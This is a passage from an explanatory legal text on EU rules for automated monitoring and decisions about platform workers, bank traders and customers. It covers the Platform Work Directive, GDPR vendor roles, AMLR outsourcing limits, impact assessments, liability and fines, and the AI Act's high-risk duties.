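Within those limits, national rules can matter a great deal, as in Germany, where works councils have a say before an employer installs technology that can monitor staff. To uncover crimes at work, the German data protection act also requires the employer to have documented facts that give reason to suspect a particular employee. That rule is hard to reconcile with software that scans everyone to find a suspect, so the employer needs another justification for the scan. A works agreement could help by specifying which channels the software reads, who sees a flagged message first, and how soon the company deletes false alerts. It could also apply purpose limitation in a way the works council can check, by forbidding managers to use the alerts in performance reviews.

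### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has gone further for people who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Its rules on these systems protect employees, the self-employed and workers engaged through a subcontractor. Covering subcontracted workers is important because *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery.

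Article 7 bans some monitoring outright, even for fraud detection. A platform may not use automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or about private conversations, including those with other workers. It may not collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work, or use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union or take collective action, or to infer matters such as health or religion. For example, a platform can analyse the route of a paid trip, but it cannot track the driver's location after she finishes work to see whether she meets another driver it suspects.

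Platforms must tell drivers, by their first working day, what the software monitors and which kinds of decision it takes or supports. They must also disclose the main parameters, their relative importance, and the grounds on which the platform may restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Workers' representatives must receive a more detailed explanation before the platform starts using a system.

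Article 10(5) of the directive requires a human being to take every decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. It has no test of significance and none of the exceptions in Article 22(2) of the GDPR, so it would have prohibited the blocks at issue in the Uber case however long they lasted. PPC Land suggests that the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct, but the directive would still require a person to make any decision to suspend a driver.

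Article 10(5) does not define what it means for a person to "take" a decision, so a platform might appoint an employee to confirm 300 suspensions an hour. That is harder to defend because the article also requires the staff who oversee the systems to have competence, training and the authority to override them, and forbids the platform to dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how the automated decisions affect workers. Neither the GDPR nor the AMLR gives comparable protection to bank analysts whose managers think they disagree with a model too often.

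Article 11 entitles the driver to an explanation of the decision and to a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons with her. For a suspension, a termination or a refusal to pay, the platform must give its reasons in writing no later than the day the decision takes effect. She can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned written answer. These rights apply even if software only supported the decision, so she does not first have to prove that no human really took it.

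### Four countries on time

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. The survey itself, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026), also reports that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law.

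France was still drafting its law on the eve of the deadline (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026), so the drivers who started the Uber case do not yet have the rights their complaint might seem to call for. Workers generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Until they do, most of the EU's roughly 43 million platform workers have to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing national law.

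### A driver and a trader compared

Suppose surveillance software flags a bond trader's message containing the words "let's talk outside". Her manager reads the alert and suspends her the same afternoon. The Platform Work Directive does not protect her because a bank is not a labour platform.

| | Driver, once national law implements the directive | Trader employed by a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension by software alone | Prohibited | Prohibited if the effect is significant, unless an exception in Article 22(2) GDPR applies |
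| Reasons for a suspension | In writing, even if software only supported the decision | Under the GDPR, the system's logic only if the decision was fully automated; otherwise national labour law |
| Private conversations | Automated systems may not process them | Monitoring possible within strict limits |
| Data on emotions | Automated systems may not process them | The AI Act bans inferring emotions from face or voice, with medical and safety exceptions, but not from text |
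| Information for workers' representatives | Before the platform uses the system | Depends mainly on national law |

The trader is better protected in other ways. She will often keep her salary during a suspension, and if she is dismissed, she can usually make the bank justify its decision in a labour court. A self-employed driver loses income as soon as the account closes and may not have access to a labour court. The European Court of Human Rights also protects employees' correspondence. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), it found that Romanian courts had failed an engineer whose employer had read his private messages, partly because they had not established whether the employer had told him beforehand how extensive the monitoring would be.

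The trader learns nothing from this about how the software works. Because her manager made the decision, she is in much the same position as a bank customer whose account an analyst closed. She can ask for the alert and correct a factual error, for example if "outside" referred to lunch, but she probably cannot find out why the tool flagged her message out of 200,000 that day. It might give extra weight to messages sent after 6 p.m. The AI Act's right to an explanation could help her later if the tool counts as a high-risk system for monitoring workers.

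The bank has a reason to keep its search terms secret, since traders who know them can avoid them. If it has reported a suspicious trade to the market supervisor, it also must not tell the trader about the report. But the directive requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their systems and the grounds for a suspension, even though drivers can also learn to avoid detection. A bank could give its traders the same kind of information without publishing a list of phrases. Whether it has to depends, for now, mostly on national law and the works council.

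## Who is responsible when a vendor's system decides

The importer's bank might buy its sanctions list from one company, a fraud score from another and a monitoring model from a third. If one of these products leads the bank to close her account by mistake, she needs to know who must explain the decision, correct the data and pay for her loss.

### Processor, separate controller or joint controller

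Under the GDPR, a company's role depends on what it decides, whatever the contract calls it. A processor may choose technical details such as the servers, but it becomes a controller for any processing whose purposes and means it determines. If a bank and its vendor determine them together, they are joint controllers. They must then divide the compliance responsibilities between them, but the people whose data they process can exercise their rights against either.

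One vendor can have different roles for different operations. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, calls for a case-by-case analysis of each organisation that helps to build a training dataset. The same approach suits compliance products:

| Product or activity | Vendor's likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screening list | Separate controller | The vendor decides whom to list and sells the same profiles to many banks |
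| Fraud score based on many companies' data | Separate controller, or joint controller if the banks help design the data pool | The vendor chooses the data and the method for its own product |
| Monitoring model run for one bank | Processor | The bank decides whom to monitor, why, and at what threshold |
| Training the vendor's general product on the bank's data | Controller | The vendor is improving something it sells to others |

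If the vendor is a separate controller, the importer can ask it directly to correct a false entry. The vendor must then tell every bank that received the entry, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A vendor that supplies scores may also have to give her an explanation, because under the SCHUFA judgment calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. The bank remains responsible for what it does with the list or score.

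A bank is most likely to overlook the use of its data to train the vendor's general product, since this may appear only in a clause about "service improvement". The vendor needs its own legal ground for the training, and the bank needs one for supplying the data. From July 2027, the AMLR's ban on commercial use will be another obstacle. Because the vendor sells the model, the ban may apply even though the vendor could argue that a better model helps to prevent money laundering everywhere. A bank should prohibit this reuse in the contract unless it can justify it.

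### What the contract must provide

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract with every processor. Among other things, the processor must follow documented instructions, help the bank answer people's requests, and allow audits. A contract that merely repeats those words will not help much when the importer asks why the software flagged her. The bank normally has one month to answer, so it needs to have agreed in advance that the vendor will supply:

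- the values the system used for her, and their sources;
- the score, the threshold, and the version of the model or list at the time;
- reasons that the vendor has tested by changing the facts on that version;
- notice of each update, with error rates before and after;
- a way to rerun old versions, even after the contract ends;
- permission to show confidential material to a data protection authority or court.

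The last item follows from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, since the bank cannot give a court a formula it has never seen.

Article 28 does not apply to a vendor that is a separate controller, so the bank has to negotiate for these items. A small bank may have little bargaining power, but it could negotiate together with other banks or buy a simpler product. The vendor's refusal to help does not excuse the bank for giving a poor explanation.

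### What a bank may not outsource

Article 18 of the AMLR lets obliged entities, such as banks, outsource many tasks if they notify their supervisor first. The bank remains fully liable for what the provider does and must be able to show the supervisor that it understands the provider's approach. Recital 22 applies a similar principle to credit intermediaries. If an intermediary acts for a bank that grants the loan, the anti-money laundering duties fall on the bank alone.

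The bank may not outsource certain tasks at all:

- proposing and approving its business-wide risk assessment;
- approving its internal policies, procedures and controls;
- deciding a customer's risk profile;
- deciding to enter into a business relationship or carry out an occasional transaction;
- reporting suspicions, except to another obliged entity in the same group and member state;
- approving the criteria for detecting suspicious or unusual transactions.

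A bank that buys a risk score from a vendor can still decide the customer's risk profile itself if it treats the score as one piece of information. But if the bank's software turns every score above 80 into a "high risk" rating, the vendor has in substance decided the profile. The bank could argue that it chose the threshold, but that argument is weak if the bank does not know what a score of 80 means or how often such a score is wrong.

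The rule on detection criteria is harder to apply to machine learning. A compliance officer can approve a rule about €10,000 in cash by reading it. A learned model has no such list of criteria, so the officer has to approve its inputs, threshold and test results instead. This reading seems reasonable, because otherwise no bank could buy a complex model. It also means that a vendor may not change the model without asking the bank, since the bank would then be using criteria that nobody there had approved.

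The list does not mention ending a relationship, so a bank might be able to pay an outside firm to make that decision. The bank would still be liable for it, and Article 76(5) would still require meaningful human intervention.

### Shared monitoring and the Dutch experiment

Money launderers often move funds through several banks, and each bank sees only its own part of the chain. Five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in 2020 to look for such chains. The banks supplied payment data about business customers, with names replaced by codes. TMNL's models searched the combined data and sent alerts to the banks, which investigated their own customers.

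The project was controversial on data protection grounds. When the Dutch government proposed a law in 2022 to give joint monitoring a firmer basis, the Dutch data protection authority warned that it would make mass surveillance by banks possible.

The banks decided in 2024 to end TMNL in its existing form because of the AMLR. Article 75 will allow banks to share information in a partnership only where strictly necessary for customer due diligence or for reporting suspicions. The information must concern customers who are associated with higher risk, or about whom the bank needs more information to determine whether they are. TMNL had combined data on business customers generally, including those nobody had reason to suspect.

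Supervisors must check a partnership under Article 75 before it starts, and the participants must first assess its impact on data protection. They must record every exchange, and may share AI-generated information only if the process was under adequate human oversight. A bank may not refuse or drop a customer because of another bank's information without assessing that information itself.

These limits will probably make some laundering harder to find. An account that only passes money on can look ordinary until someone sees the accounts on either side of it, so a system that starts from known high-risk customers may never examine it. But a shared system can spread one bank's mistake. If the importer's bank wrongly suspects her and tells four others, she may be unable to open an account anywhere. The duty to make a separate assessment reduces that danger, provided the other banks do more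 than read the first bank's conclusion.

Banks may be tempted to rely on the category of customers about whom they need more information, since a bank can claim to need more information about almost anyone. If the category covered every customer, the restriction to higher risk would have no effect, so a bank should be able to point to something specific about the importer that raised the question.

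### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. This expressly includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The decision need not be based "solely" on automation, as it must be under Article 22, so a bank cannot avoid the assessment by having analysts review the alerts. Large-scale use of sensitive or criminal data also triggers the duty, so a model that monitors a million customers will almost certainly need an assessment.

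The article lists four things that the assessment must contain. For a monitoring model, they might look like this:

| Required content | What the bank should record |
|---|---|
| The processing and its purposes | Every data source, model and vendor, and every action the software can take by itself |
| Necessity and proportionality | How much better the model detects laundering than a simpler one that uses less data |
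| Risks to people | Wrong flags, blocks and closures, how long they last, and whether some groups suffer more of them |
| Measures against those risks | Time limits, human review, bias tests, and who can switch the model off |

An assessment is more useful when it estimates how many people the system will harm, because a "medium" rating for the risk of wrongful blocking gives the bank very little information. In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, the system wrongly flagged 9,990 honest ones. If it blocks the accounts of 5% of them, about 500 people lose access. At an average of three days each, that is 1,500 days without an account. If blocks expire after six hours unless an analyst confirms them, the total falls to about 125 days, assuming that analysts confirm none of the mistaken ones. The bank can later compare these estimates with what happened.

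The bank must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate ask for the views of customers or their representatives. If a high risk remains despite its measures, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes. In practice, it should decide in advance what will trigger a review, for instance a vendor's update, a new data source, or a doubling of wrongful blocks. A vendor can supply much of the technical information, but its standard assessment will not cover the bank's thresholds or customers.

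### Reconstructing a decision after an update

If the vendor replaces the model after it has flagged the importer, the bank can explain the flag only from a record it made at the time. That record should include:

- the input values as they stood then, with their sources and dates;
- the versions of the model, the sanctions list and the software that prepared the data;
- the score, the threshold and any reasons the system produced;
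- what the software did, and when;
- what the analyst opened, concluded and changed.

Detailed logs are cheap to store. A record of 400 numbers takes up about 3 kilobytes, so 100,000 alerts a year would need roughly 320 megabytes. Old models and documents need more space, but many alerts can share one saved copy of a model. Data minimisation is a more serious objection, because a detailed log holds a lot of information about the customer. The bank can respond by logging decisions and alerts in full, keeping much less about payments that raised no concern, and restricting who can read the records.

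Language models hosted by an outside company pose an extra problem, because the company may withdraw a version that the bank cannot copy. The bank should save the full prompt, the documents the model retrieved, its settings and its output. Even with identical settings, a second run may give a different answer. For important decisions, it is therefore safer to test the model's stated reasons at the time than to rely on the same version being available a year later.

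A bank can easily check whether its logs are good enough by picking 50 old alerts every few months and asking someone who did not work on them to reproduce the scores from the logs. If that person cannot reproduce some of the scores, the bank has found the problem before a customer or court does.

### Complaints, compensation and fines

The importer can complain to a data protection authority, sue the bank or the vendor, or both. If the authority does not tell her within three months how her complaint is progressing, she can take the authority to court too. She may also claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR for financial loss or other harm, such as distress, caused by a breach of the regulation.

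Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a person harmed by an automated decision does not have to work out how the bank and its vendor divided their duties. A vendor acting as a processor is liable only if it broke a rule addressed to processors or ignored the bank's lawful instructions. But where the bank and the vendor are both responsible for the same damage, each is liable to her for all of it. If a mistaken block by the vendor's system cost her a €12,000 order, she could recover the full sum from the bank, which could then claim the vendor's share. A company escapes liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

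Liability for a fine depends mainly on who was bound by the rule that was broken, according to draft guidelines the EDPB adopted in September 2026. The controller must answer the importer's access request, so a vendor acting as processor would not normally be fined for a missing explanation. Each company has its own duty to keep data secure. In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid app, the Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a controller for what a processor did on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way to which the controller could not reasonably have agreed.

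An authority can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. A bank that bought a model without asking how it works would struggle to deny negligence. Under the EDPB's draft, a minor breach will usually lead to a reprimand at most, while other breaches carry a strong presumption in favour of a fine.

The maximum fine for failures such as a missing processor contract or impact assessment is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is half the maximum for breaches of people's rights. National authorities imposed €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, according to the EDPB (2026). They can also order a company to change or stop its processing. An order to switch off a bank's only monitoring model could be more serious than a fine, because the bank would still have to monitor its customers.

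### Compliance systems under the AI Act

The AI Act imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring but not fraud detection or money-laundering checks. Software that only confirms that the importer is the person shown in her passport is also not in the high-risk category for biometrics.

The exception for fraud detection is hard to justify by the harm to customers, since a frozen account can hurt a customer more than a refused loan. It can be defended on practical grounds, because banks have to stop fraud quickly and already have supervisors. But those supervisors look mainly at whether banks catch criminals, so the GDPR remains the main protection for people whom a fraud system wrongly flags.

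A system outside the high-risk list can still be illegal. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including the prediction of individual criminal offences. Article 5 limits that ban to predictions based solely on profiling or on personality traits. A model that rated the importer as a likely money launderer from her age, nationality and occupation would run a considerable risk of breaching the ban. A model that responds to suspicious payments and helps an analyst examine them is much less likely to breach it, though the boundary is unclear because analysing someone's payments can also be profiling.

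A bank that uses a high-risk credit system is a "deployer", with duties under Articles 26 and 27. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, report serious incidents, and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. It must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. Article 86 also gives applicants the right to an explanation.

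Deployers must generally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and banks must keep them as part of their records under financial services law. Six months would be too short for many disputes. If an applicant learns of a refusal in January and complains in September, the minimum period will already have passed.

A bank can take on the heavier duties of a provider if it uses a product for a new purpose, such as using a purchased fraud score to decide who gets a loan. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, specifies that the original vendor must then supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The vendor has no such duty if it clearly stated that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Vendors will presumably add this statement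 to their terms.

The 2026 amendments also affect who may run a bias test. A company that uses sensitive data to detect bias may not let "other parties" access that data. A bank that wants its vendor to test the model may therefore have to run the vendor's test on its own computers. The bank could argue that a processor is not another party, but the regulation does not settle this.

The postponed rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the rules they cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

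The exemption for older systems also covers later sales, so a vendor that lawfully sold a credit model before December 2027 may keep selling the same model to new banks as long as the design does not change significantly. Routine retraining on newer data probably does not count as a significant change, but replacing a logistic regression with a neural network probably does. Vendors will therefore have some incentive to keep an old design, even if a new one would treat applicants better.

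Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties, and €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices. A bank's financial supervisor will normally enforce the rules for its high-risk systems, so that supervisor and the data protection authority could separately investigate the same faulty credit model.

### The missing joint guidelines

By early December 2026, the Commission and the EDPB had apparently not published their promised joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR, even as a draft for consultation. An official had said in March that the two bodies would issue them without waiting for the pending amendments to the two laws (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*).

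Their content is known only from officials' remarks. Roccia reports in *A view from Brussels* that an EDPB legal officer said in June they would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They might also confirm that a company can put the data protection and fundamental rights assessments in one document. The officer added that a system that needs a fundamental rights assessment will most likely need a data protection assessment too, but not necessarily the reverse. This fits banks, where a credit model will need both and a money-laundering model will usually need only the data protection assessment.

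Banks can combine their paperwork without waiting for the guidelines, because the amended Article 27 already lets them refer to the data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, in the fundamental rights assessment. Unofficial comparisons can also help in the meantime. One, in Fazlioglu's *EU AI Act* (2026), maps overlaps in human oversight, traceability and enforcement. But complying with the AI Act does not prove that a bank complies with the GDPR. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two special provisions, one on bias testing and one on supervised trials of new systems, so a credit model that meets every technical standard could still make unlawful automated decisions.
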